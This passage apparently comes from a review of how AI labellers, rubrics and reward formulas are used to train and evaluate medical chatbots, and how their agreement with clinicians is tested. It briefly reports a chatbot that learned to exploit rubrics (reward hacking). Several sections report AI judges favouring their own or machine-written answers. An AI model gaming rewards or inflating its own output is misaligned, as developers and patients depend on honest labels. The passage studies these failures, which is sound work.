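For the third method, Dou and colleagues replaced the clinician's flowchart with language models that planned the consultation. A "planner" read the patient's opening message, listed steps for that complaint, and set a goal for the next turn. A "ranker" then chose the reply that better met the goal. It rated about 60% of the pairs as equal, usually because neither reply followed the plan. For those pairs, a "rethinker" wrote a third reply, which was paired with each original reply and marked as preferred.

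### Why bare preference taught the model to ask less

The main test used 72 cases from a Chinese textbook on standardized patients, people trained to act out an illness for medical students to practise on. In this test, GPT-4 played the patient from a script written by experts and volunteered no information. The chatbot had up to five rounds of conversation, which people then scored against a checklist for the case.

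| How the team labelled the pairs | Main symptoms collected | Tests recommended | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4's bare preference | 6.6% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Flowchart rules with dependency weights | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| Planning agents | 32.1% | 58.6% | 67.5% |

After training on GPT-4's bare preference, the chatbot recommended more tests and diagnosed slightly better, but collected even fewer symptoms than before. This happened because GPT-4 judged whether a reply dealt with the patient's immediate question, and it favoured ChatGPT's replies, which tended to give advice without asking anything. The flowchart rules favoured the doctors' replies, which asked more. DPO then made the chatbot's replies more like the ones the labels favoured.

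The clinical content of the rules did not prevent this on its own. With equal weights and without considering later turns, the flowchart method did about as well on the simulated patients as bare preference. Adding the order of the steps changed what the chatbot asked and recommended. Looking further ahead in the dialogue improved symptom collection but not the choice of tests.

The planning agents did best, and the three methods ranked in the same order on symptoms and diagnoses when the team repeated the experiment with another base model, Qwen-7B. But with only 72 cases, the 11-point lead over the flowchart in correct diagnoses is rather uncertain. The cases had an average of 7.3 main symptoms, of which the best chatbot found only two or three. Part of its lead may also come from imitating the rethinker's new replies, the problem that Sharma and colleagues raised.

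When the team trained only on pairs containing the rethinker's replies, symptom collection reached 54.5%, but the chatbot became worse at answering direct questions. To correct this, the team brought back GPT-4's bare preference to rank the two original replies in each tied pair. This preference for advice over questions had been harmful on its own, but combined with the rethinker's replies it improved the answers, while symptom collection fell to 32.1%.

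Dou and colleagues never report how often any of the three sets of labels agreed with physicians' choices. They corrected 1,800 of GPT-4's rule scores by hand to train a smaller scorer and compared the two scorers on 600 samples, but say only that the two performed comparably. The evidence for their labels is therefore the behaviour of the trained chatbots, which is arguably the more important test but can't show whether the labels match doctors' preferences. The high number of ties is a reason to doubt that they do. The researchers attribute the ties to real doctors skipping steps to save time. They sided with the planner because they consider thorough questioning vital for safety, so the resulting standard is a language model's idea of a complete consultation.

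A fixed order of steps can also be dangerous. Reply B sends the woman with swollen lips to emergency care without asking her anything. A flowchart that puts questions first would reduce the value of that advice to a tenth, so it would need a branch for emergencies before the first question.

### Do more detailed principles help?

A constitution is easier to write than a flowchart, because it states general principles and leaves the labeller to apply them. *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (Redgate, Bean and Mahdi, 2024) tested how much a constitution's wording matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a patient, a doctor, and a critic who gave the doctor feedback after a first conversation. The doctor then repeated the conversation with access to the feedback.

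The critic worked from one of four texts. The longest listed best practices for patient-centred communication under six headings, such as gathering information and responding to emotions. The second covered only empathy, the third included little beyond the fact that the feedback was for a doctor, and the fourth gave no guidance. The researchers then recruited 215 members of the public to compare the final conversations.

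The raters preferred the conversations based on the long constitution for how well they built a relationship, involved the patient in decisions and responded to emotions. No text had a clear advantage in gathering and providing information. The long constitution did worse than no guidance at making sure that patients knew how to look after their health. Many raters also disliked wordy or overly emotional replies, even when they rated them as more empathetic.

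Redgate and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate empathy by adding sensitive phrases, while gathering information takes planning. A simpler explanation may be that the long constitution contained dozens of points and the critic had only 100 words for its feedback, so it must have left most of them out. The evidence is also thin. Each constitution produced only two conversations, one per patient, which adding raters can't make up for, and nobody trained a model on the feedback. Still, the result fits with that of Dou and colleagues. "Ask open-ended questions" is sound advice for any consultation, but a labeller can't learn from it that this patient should be asked about their breathing.

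### Rubrics drafted by models and checked by clinicians

Case-specific criteria can do that, but training needs thousands of cases. By 2025, developers were using language models to write most of the criteria. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a paper on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, reports that when a language model wrote the rubrics alone, they were too similar and sometimes missed the central point of a case.

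Medical experts then defined the broad dimensions to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy and empathy. Language models proposed criteria under each, and in-house clinicians picked those that suited the case and gave each a weight from −10 to +10. Language models expanded this seed set, and the company trained a separate model, the rubrics generator, to write new criteria on its own. It did this for each stretch of conversation as the chatbot practised on simulated patients. According to the paper, clinicians validated all the criteria, but this can hardly be true of those written during the chatbot's training.

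The team compared the generator's criteria with experts' choices for 100 cases and found them 92.7% consistent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because two criteria counted as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension, so "asks about breathing" could match "asks about diet", and because GPT-4.1, another language model, judged the matches. A stricter test would check whether the generated and expert rubrics rank the same replies in the same order. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) uses that design for software that writes clinical notes, comparing rubrics that clinicians and a language model each wrote from the same case materials.

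The next version changed the clinicians' job again. According to *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the chatbot had learned to exploit rubrics that depended only on the patient's question. The company kept a core set of these criteria and added a second set that changes during training. A language model searches high-scoring replies for hidden faults and drafts criteria against them, and human experts approve the drafts instead of writing the rules. A new criterion takes effect only if the chatbot often violates it, and is dropped once violations have almost stopped. This keeps the experts' attention on current problems, though somebody has to keep measuring the old ones in case they return.

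Other projects divide the work between models and people. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), language models draft, score and revise lists of what a competent clinician would ask, and the accepted lists go to human annotators. Some developers also give the drafting model medical literature. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) reports that rubrics based on retrieved evidence covered more of the key points in reference rubrics than those written without retrieval. When Geng and colleagues added retrieval to their method, their UltraMedical score rose only from 83.6% to 84.3%.

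### What clinicians corrected in ProMedical

ProMedical, which appeared in April 2026, covers about 52,000 medical questions. Experts wrote general instructions for writing rubrics, and the language model Gemini 3 Pro drafted a rubric for each question. In each round, clinicians corrected a batch of 500 rubrics, and the corrected versions became examples for the next round. By the end, 96.4% of the drafts passed expert review. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 1,900 questions have a faulty rubric that no clinician has corrected. Another model, GPT-4.1, then judged replies to the questions against the rubrics, and Geng and colleagues report that its judgements were 93.2% consistent with those of human experts.

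One example shows the kind of fault that clinicians catch in a draft rubric. A user wrote "If you are a doctor, please answer" and asked what to expect after an elderly aunt's diagnosis of liver cancer. The draft told the labeller to veto any reply that broke the role by admitting to being an AI, so an otherwise good reply failed. The expert reviewer split the criterion in two: the reply should have the tone of a senior cancer doctor, and it must not pretend to be one.

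The researchers found that many of GPT-4.1's errors, before experts corrected them, came from the wording of the criteria. Loose criteria for information about medical risks accounted for 23% of the errors, and unclear standards for judging whether the opening sentence answered the question accounted for another 19%. The paper contradicts itself on whether the loose risk criteria made the labeller too strict or too lenient.

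Specific criteria may also help human raters agree. Physicians who checked replies against the ProMedical rubrics reached a weighted kappa of 0.88, while the HealthBench physicians reached a little under 0.4 on criteria that apply to many conversations. The two studies differ in other ways, including the questions and the choice of physicians, so the wording of the criteria is only one possible explanation. Judging a single pair against its ProMedical rubric took a physician about 30 minutes. At $100 an hour, that would cost $50, ten times as much as the three-minute comparison in the earlier estimate.

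### A rubric for the patient with swollen lips

A usable criterion describes something a reader can find in the reply. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) gives its rubric-writing model examples of criteria to avoid, including "Doctor was helpful" and "Provides good advice". The instructions in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) call for yes-or-no criteria that use real values from the patient's record. For example, a criterion should check that the reply gives creatinine, a measure of kidney function, as 0.9 mg/dL, not merely that it mentions creatinine. For safety-critical decisions, one criterion must check that the reply does not make a dangerous recommendation.

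The table applies this advice to the woman who started lisinopril two weeks ago. The criteria and points are examples, and a clinician would have to approve them before anyone used them for training.

| Vague criterion | Observable criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the problem seriously | Tells her to get emergency care now | +10 | No | Yes |
| Handles the medicine well | Tells her to take no more lisinopril tablets | +8 | No | Yes |
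| Gives safety advice | Tells her to call an ambulance if her tongue swells or she has trouble breathing or swallowing | +7 | No | Yes |
| Gathers information | Asks whether she has trouble breathing or swallowing | +4 | No | No |
| Is kind | Acknowledges that the swelling is worrying | +2 | Yes | No |
| Avoids bad advice | Tells her that she can wait until tomorrow | −10 | Yes | No |

The last row is easy to misread because "yes" means that the reply contains the dangerous advice. Baichuan's engineers found that a language model often judged whether the reply was good or bad overall here, instead of whether it contained the advice. For negative criteria, they used a separate prompt to instruct the model to check only whether the unwanted behaviour is present.

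*Baichuan-M3* turns the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (points for all criteria met − sum of the negative points) / sum of all points, ignoring signs

The negative points sum to −10 and the denominator is 41. Reply A scores 2 − 10 = −8, so its reward is (−8 + 10) / 41, or 0.05. Reply B scores 25 points, so its reward is 0.85.

The formula ranks these two replies correctly, but it has weaknesses. A third reply, C, could be kind, ask about her breathing, tell her to stop the tablets and explain when to call an ambulance, but otherwise advise her to see her doctor tomorrow. It would score 0.51, more than half of reply B's score, for advice that could kill her. An empty reply would score 0.24, well above reply A, only because it contains no dangerous advice.

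Geng and colleagues treat safety as a veto to prevent such trade-offs. Their reward adds a proficiency score between 0 and 1 to a small bonus for qualities such as empathy, caps the sum slightly above 1, and subtracts a penalty for each safety violation. The penalty is at least as large as the cap, so an unsafe reply can never score above zero. With a bonus of 0.1 for kindness and a penalty of 1.2 per violation, reply B scores 0.86 and reply C about −0.44.

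But an empty reply gets 0 and still beats reply C, because the veto covers only harmful advice and an empty reply gives none. In this case silence is just as dangerous, so the rubric's author should make the veto apply to any reply that doesn't tell her to get emergency care now. Replies A and C and the empty reply would then score below zero, and only reply B would stay above it.

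## Comparing the AI labeller's verdicts with clinicians' verdicts

A good rubric is of little use if the AI labeller applies it differently from a clinician. For each of the six criteria in the rubric for the woman with swollen lips, a developer can collect clinicians' yes-or-no verdicts and compare them with the labeller's. The level of agreement depends heavily on how the developer sets up the comparison.

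### Setting up a fair comparison

The developer should finish the labeller's instructions before the comparison and without using the test cases, because instructions tuned on the test cases will look better than they are. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, refined their prompt on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then froze it and ran it on real patients' questions.

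The labeller and the clinicians should judge the same replies using the same information. If only the labeller receives the patient's list of medicines, some of the disagreement will come from that difference. The clinicians should work alone, without knowing which chatbot wrote a reply or what verdict the labeller gave. They should also know the field. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) warn in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that a labeller can look good merely because the human raters are weak.

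The test set needs enough hard cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the lowest-rated group, but on only 1.9% in the group where nearly all ratings were favourable. This is partly automatic, since a near-perfect rating requires physicians to agree. Still, a test set full of easy replies will produce high agreement even for a careless labeller.

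Results for each criterion matter more than the average across criteria. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 19.2% of cases about expressing uncertainty, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 30.0% of those about asking for missing context. Several clinicians have to rate the same items so that the developer can compare how often the labeller agrees with clinicians with how often clinicians agree with each other.

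### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned this last comparison into a rule for deciding whether a model may replace a human rater. Their alternative annotator test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and measures whether the labeller or the omitted rater agrees better with the remaining raters.

Suppose three clinicians, Novak, Osei and Park, mark 100 replies as safe or unsafe. The developer leaves out Novak. For each reply, the labeller's score is the share of the other two clinicians who gave the same mark as the labeller, and Novak's score works the same way. Two proportions then summarise the 100 replies:

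ρ(AI) = share of replies on which the labeller scores at least as high as Novak

ρ(Novak) = share of replies on which Novak scores at least as high as the labeller

The labeller and Novak tie when they give the same mark or when Osei and Park disagree with each other, so the result depends only on replies where the labeller and Novak differ and Osei and Park agree. Suppose there are 14 such replies, and Osei and Park agree with Novak on nine and with the labeller on five. Then ρ(AI) is 0.91 and ρ(Novak) is 0.95.

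The labeller is allowed to do slightly worse because it costs so much less. It beats Novak if a t-test shows that the gap is smaller than a chosen margin, ε:

t = (ρ(Novak) − ρ(AI) − ε) / (s / √n)

Here *n* is the number of replies and *s* is the standard deviation of the reply-by-reply differences, about 0.37 in this example. With ε at 0.2, *t* is −4.3 and the labeller clearly wins. With ε at 0.1, *t* is −1.6, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. The developer repeats the procedure for Osei and Park and corrects for running several related tests. The labeller passes if it wins against at least half of the clinicians, which here means two of the three.

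Whether a model passes depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed at margins above 0.3 and failed at margins below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing an expert saves more money. In medicine, the larger margin for experts gives the labeller the most leeway where its mistakes could do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues also let researchers consider the consequences of mistakes when choosing a margin, which would justify a much smaller one for safety labels.

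Rare labels cause another problem. If each clinician flags five of the 100 replies as unsafe, a labeller that marks everything safe can do worse than any one of them on at most five replies, so it would pass even with a margin of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest giving more weight to replies with the rarer label, so that safe and unsafe replies count equally overall. But with only five unsafe replies, the weighted test has the statistical power of about 19 replies instead of 100. Testing safety labels properly therefore requires far more unsafe replies than a random sample would contain.

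The researchers tested six models on ten datasets. In one, experts answered ten questions about the emotional support that replies offered to queer teenagers. Two models passed overall, but on four of the ten questions none did. The models tended to fail on questions that required emotional insight or an understanding of context, and completeness was one of the weak points. In another dataset, experts chose the better of two conversations, as a preference labeller does, and no model passed.

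*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people rate every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI's label, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. By default, the labeller passes if the swap can be shown to increase disagreement by less than 10%. Even this version would exclude most HealthBench cases, because only two physicians rated each of them.

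Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on up to 20 datasets each. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets.

When people hardly agree, even a random labeller can pass this test, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. In their data, agreement was 0.28 for preferences between texts, but only 0.01 to 0.12 for preferences between generated images, videos or speech recordings. The three psychiatrists' scores for respecting an AI's limits, with an ICC of 0.087, would probably fall below that threshold too.

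### Results in medicine

Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1, OpenAI's grader for HealthBench, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' marks. F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" with the F1 for "not met". Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

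OpenAI reports agreement of 55% to 75% both between GPT-4.1 and physicians and among physicians. These figures can't be raw agreement, because physicians gave matching marks on 77.5% of all cases. They are probably F1 scores for different types of criteria. GPT-4.1 therefore does about as well as a physician on a task where physicians often disagree.

Collaco and colleagues found much higher agreement in a study with real patients. Their labeller checked 1,285 exchanges between a Mayo Clinic chatbot and 112 patients who had questions about their surgery. Two physicians independently classified each exchange by whether the question was within the chatbot's remit and whether the chatbot had handled it properly, then resolved disagreements by discussion. The labeller chose the same class as the physicians, out of four, for 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. It rejected 322 of the 357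 replies that the physicians considered wrong and 50 of the 928 they considered right.

The labeller had help from the physicians' decision rules, which were in its prompt, and from approved clinical guidance for the questions. It also ran on the same model as the chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the two may have had some of the same weaknesses. Because patients contributed about 11 exchanges each on average, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the paper's interval for kappa (0.823 to 0.882) suggests.

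In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) had chatbots answer 400 questions about eyes taken from YouTube comments. Two language models judged each reply, and a third broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and a trainee then rated 640 of the replies. On accuracy, the AI verdicts agreed with the ophthalmologist's ratings at a kappa of 0.788 and with the trainee's at 0.745, while the two doctors agreed with each other at 0.664.

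The senior ophthalmologist had also written the reference answers that the models used, so the models' verdicts partly reproduced that doctor's views. This doesn't readily explain why the models agreed so well with the trainee. The choice of replies to check is a bigger concern. The AI had called only about 300 of the 6,400 replies inaccurate, and the team wanted roughly equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate ones. The team must therefore have checked nearly all the replies the AI rejected, but only about one in 18 of those it accepted. If the ophthalmologist would have faulted only 5% of all the accepted replies, the AI missed about as many errors as it flagged.

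In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of three language models, which they call a jury. After they removed differences in strictness, the jury's intraclass correlation (ICC) with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. But the comparison used 56 items, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury's ICC was 0.10 to 0.69. The jury agreed with clinicians more closely than they agreed with each other on answers to patients' questions, but less closely on clinical notes. On the patients' questions, even BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a text resembles a reference answer, had a higher ICC (0.668) than the jury (0.625). Agreeing with clinicians more closely than they agree with each other is therefore weak evidence of clinical judgement.

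Some of the best results concern summaries of patients' records. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and clinicians' scores on PDSQI-9, which has nine quality criteria. According to *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI judges in healthcare, the best labeller reached an ICC of 0.818 and took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models checked whether summaries contained particular facts. The jury agreed with the majority verdict of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, though the confidence intervals overlap.

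The table gives the main figures. A dash means the quoted paper or review gives no figure comparing clinicians with one another in its main text.

| Task | Type | Reference | Between clinicians | AI and clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench criteria | Dialogue | Physicians' marks | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| Questions about surgery | Dialogue | Two physicians' consensus | – | Kappa 0.852 |
| Eye questions: accuracy | Dialogue | Senior ophthalmologist | Kappa 0.664 | Kappa 0.788 |
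| Eye questions: empathy | Dialogue | Senior ophthalmologist | Kappa 0.650 | Kappa 0.791 |
| Eye questions: completeness | Dialogue | Senior ophthalmologist | Kappa 0.572 | Kappa 0.436 |
| MedHELM: patients' questions | Dialogue | Clinicians' scores | ICC 0.520 | ICC 0.625 |
| MedHELM: clinical notes | Document | Clinicians' scores | ICC 0.458 | ICC 0.305 |
| Facts in clinical summaries | Document | Majority of seven physicians | Kappa 0.67 | Kappa 0.81 |
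| Summaries of records | Document | Clinicians' scores | – | ICC 0.818 |

Kappas and ICCs measure different things, so figures can be compared only within a row. Several of the "dialogue" rows cover a single question and answer, not a consultation in which the chatbot has to choose its next question.

### Why omissions, harm and empathy are harder to judge

Completeness was the only criterion in the eye study on which the AI agreed with the doctors less than they agreed with each other. A reply got full marks for completeness if it addressed every medical question the patient had explicitly asked, even if it left out an important warning.

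Genovese and colleagues also find across the literature that AI judges agree best with clinicians on concrete, observable properties. Their clearest example is a study by Diekmann and colleagues, in which three experts and five open models rated each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The models' average accuracy was 0.98 on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 0.70 on the extent of possible harm, 0.68 on missing content and 0.49 on empathy. One model scored 0.13 on missing content.

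Some of the high figures were easy to reach because most answers were acceptable, so a model could score well by always choosing the most common category. But the researchers also wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted medical consensus, and the models identified nearly all of them.

A labeller can check a false statement against a guideline. To notice an omission, the labeller must first work out what the reply should have contained, which is much of the clinical problem itself. Judging harm also requires predicting what the patient will do with the advice. If a rubric includes a criterion such as "tells her to call an ambulance if her tongue swells", the labeller only has to check whether the reply meets it, but a rubric can help in this way only with omissions that its writer foresaw.

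Breaking a judgement into smaller pieces seems to help people too. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians checked summaries against patients' records. The clinicians agreed on 67% of sentences written by doctors, and on 89% of single claims that a language model extracted from AI-written text.

The definition of empathy matters when comparing AI and clinician ratings. Bulla and colleagues gave the top mark to any reply that answered the question and explicitly acknowledged the patient's feelings. The AI agreed well with the doctors on this, but a stock phrase is enough to meet that definition. In another study covered by the review, Li and colleagues had models rate the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 text-based counselling sessions. Detailed guidelines raised the average correlation with human ratings by about 24%, but the best model's correlation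 was still only about 0.50.

An AI labeller can be good enough for some criteria and not for others. Collaco and colleagues cite work by Williams and colleagues on replies to community health workers, where the best AI judge matched human raters on four of 11 criteria. A developer could use AI labels for those four and keep clinicians for the other seven, but an average over all 11 would not have shown which criteria the AI could label.

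### From scoring chatbots to labelling training data

Nearly all of these studies tested whether a labeller can evaluate a finished chatbot. Supplying preference labels for training is harder, partly because mistakes that cancel out in an evaluation don't cancel out in training. The physicians at the Mayo Clinic judged 72.2% of the chatbot's replies correct, and the labeller judged 71.1% correct. The estimates are close because the 50 good replies that the labeller rejected nearly offset the 35 bad ones it accepted. If the same verdicts were used as rewards, each of those 35 acceptances would reinforce a wrong reply. Collaco and colleagues investigated the reasons for the 50 rejections but not for the 35 acceptances, which matter more for safety.

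High agreement can also come from differences between questions rather than between replies. Suppose that 80% of the variation in clinicians' scores arises because chatbots answer some questions better than others, and 20% because some replies to the same question are better than others. A labeller that perfectly captured only the differences between questions would still correlate with the clinicians at about 0.89. It would be useless for preference training, because both replies in a pair answer the same message and would get the same score.

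Apart from ProMedical's comparison with experts, there is little direct evidence on how reliable medical preference labels are. Every model failed on pairs of conversations in the original annotator test, which is a reason for caution, although those models are now old.

A developer can fill this gap by testing the labeller on pairs of replies from the chatbot it will train. If three clinicians each compare 100 pairs at three minutes per pair, the work takes 15 hours and costs $1,500 at $100 an hour. Most pairs should be close enough in quality to make the choice difficult, and the clinicians should be able to mark both replies as unacceptable. Without that option, the labeller could agree perfectly with the clinicians on which of two replies is better even when both are dangerous.

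## Testing for biases that average agreement hides

Average agreement counts every mistake equally, but a labeller's mistakes do more damage when they all favour the same kind of reply. A labeller that disagrees with clinicians on 15% of pairs may be choosing at random on the hard ones, or it may be choosing the longer reply whenever the shorter one is better. In the second case, training will teach the chatbot to write longer replies.

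High agreement can also hide a labeller's failure to measure the qualities it was told to measure. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, a panel of three AI judges scored 80 summaries on four qualities, including fluency and relevance. The panel's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.87, compared with 0.82 for one expert against the others. But its score for one quality correlated almost as well, at 0.85, with the experts' scores for the other three, so the panel was in effect scoring overall quality rather than four separate qualities.

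A labeller may reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges detect omissions in answers to patients. When judge and clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the AI judge flagged a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

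### The audit at a German hospital

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, November 2026) is the most thorough medical test of such problems so far. The researchers tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, on texts that experts at University Hospital Essen had already rated. They gave each model the criteria alone, the criteria with the detailed rules from the human raters' training, and the criteria with example judgements. In a fourth set-up, they took the majority vote of three models.

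The table shows agreement as Gwet's AC1, or AC2 for scores on a scale.

| Texts | Judge's task | Among experts | AI judges and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score seven criteria from 1 to 5 | 0.96 | 0.62–0.87 |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Score eight criteria from 1 to 5 and answer two yes-or-no questions | 0.80 for scores | 0.69–0.86 |
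| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one human-written and one machine-written | Choose the better one on five criteria | 0.78 | 0.20–0.50 |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Flag clinical errors | 0.89 | 0.52–0.88 |

The judges agreed least with the experts when comparing pairs, the format that most preference training uses. When they chose which summary was more complete, their agreement with the experts ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.51 among the experts. But each format used different texts, so the audit can't show how much of the weaker agreement is due to the format.

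### Swapping the order of the replies

The easiest test is to show the labeller each pair of replies twice, swapping their order the second time. In the audit, the judges reversed between 17% and 34% of their verdicts. Every judge also agreed with the experts less often when the human-written summary came second. For MedGemma, a Google model with extra medical training, agreement fell from 54% to 30%, while for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b it fell only from 50% to 48%.

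Reversals can be even more common when the judge has to pick a winner. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports reversal rates of 24% to 53% across four judges. Allowing ties makes a judge look more consistent, because a tie in both orders counts as consistent even though it gives no preference label. Developers should therefore also report how many pairs have the same winner in both orders.

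Scoring one reply at a time doesn't entirely remove position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) changed the order in which a rubric listed its possible scores and found that judges favoured certain positions in the list, though not all judges favoured the same ones. Balancing the orders cancelled this bias, but it improved agreement with people only for strongly biased judges.

### Human-written and machine-written text

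The next test is whether the labeller favours machine-written text more than clinicians do. In the audit, experts preferred the human-written discharge summary 84.6% of the time and the machine-written one 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The judge gpt-oss-120b with example judgements, which the researchers chose because it aligned well with experts, preferred the machine-written summary 33.7% of the time. For all six judges, reversals also mostly favoured the machine-written text. MedGemma switched to it in 32% of cases and away from it in 2%.

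A Qwen model wrote the machine summaries and also served as a judge, but other judges switched towards those summaries more often than the Qwen model did. Pakull and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is a shared preference for the style of machine text rather than a model recognising its own output.

The audit's evidence that the judge prefers machine-written summaries is weaker than it looks. A judge that reverses its verdict when the order is swapped has chosen each summary once. If it chose the first summary both times, it may favor whichever comes first. Random errors would also raise the machine's share, because the experts so rarely preferred its summaries. By a rough calculation, random errors on about 30% of the pairs with a clear winner would be enough to produce the 33.7%.

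*Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) avoids the order problem because its graders scored each reply separately. The study compared the care team's replies to 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic with drafts by a GPT-4 system. Clinicians, who didn't know the source of each reply, scored the care team higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the AI drafts higher only for empathy. Using the same rubric, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 scored the AI drafts higher on all four criteria, according to the paper.

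One AI grader, Gemini, gave the AI drafts an average of 15.05 out of 20 and the care team's replies 13.14. The result for GPT-4 is uncertain because a figure caption reverses its averages. Length can't explain the preference, since the AI drafts averaged 135 words and the care team's replies 132. The AI graders hardly agreed with one another on individual replies. Their chance-corrected agreement on correctness was 0.10, compared with 0.81 for the clinicians.

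Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't remove a language model's bias towards AI-written text. *The Unreliable Judges* compared 71 human experts with six language models and found that the models favoured AI-written answers, even though neither group could reliably tell who had written them.

### A model's preference for its own answers

Some labellers also favour their own model's text over that of other models. This self-preference matters when a developer compares replies from several models, one of which is also the labeller. It is hard to distinguish from sound judgement, because a model may rank its own answer first when that answer is the best.

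Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer,

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

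Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. All eight models did this, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Measuring self-preference by counting wins would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked them highest, and its self-preference was 0.97 places. The small Qwen model overrated its own answers even though it ranked them above only 18.8% of competing answers.

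Naming the authors reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places in a subset of the questions. In 200 simulated consultations, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, but appeared at every conversation length. Doubling an answer's length was also associated with a gain of 1.31 places on the physicians' questions. Physicians have not yet finished ranking the answers, so it is unclear whether a model or its competitors judged its answers more accurately.

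Yes-or-no criteria reduce self-preference but don't eliminate it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that self-preference shifted HealthBench scores by up to about ten points out of 100. GPT-5 raised its own score by about four points. The bias was stronger for criteria about emergency referrals and for negative criteria, such as one that penalises telling the woman with swollen lips to wait until tomorrow. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five models, not from physicians.

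Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that some apparent self-preference may only reflect poor judging of hard questions, whoever wrote the answers. Pombal and colleagues partly addressed this in a programming test by comparing answers of similar difficulty, and the bias persisted for most of the strongest models. Using a labeller from a different model family is still a sensible precaution, although it won't remove a preference that all families share.

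### Experts and laypeople

A labeller may agree with people in general but not with experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose between two answers to each of 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists judged the answers in their own fields, and laypeople judged both sets.

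| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with laypeople | 80% | 80% |

The explanations that people and GPT-4 gave for their choices suggest a reason. GPT-4 tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while the experts often wanted a short answer that a client could follow. Some psychologists worried that too much information could confuse or frighten a client. GPT-4 also overlooked harmful advice that experts noticed, such as suggesting a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms.

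Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with experts to 68% and 64%, and lowered its agreement with laypeople to 76%. With 25 questions per field, a four-point change is one question. The expert role reduced GPT-4's agreement with psychologists on which mental health answer was clearer from 70% to 40%. GPT-4 is an old model, so these figures may not hold for current ones, but a developer can easily repeat the comparison. If a labeller agrees with laypeople much more than with clinicians, its labels probably reward answers that sound good to patients.

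### Repeated runs, reworded prompts and other languages

Running the labeller several times on the same pair shows how much its verdict varies by chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found low agreement between runs of the same prompt on several text-evaluation tasks. Turning off random word sampling made a model repeat its rating but lowered its agreement with people, so a consistent labeller can still be wrong.

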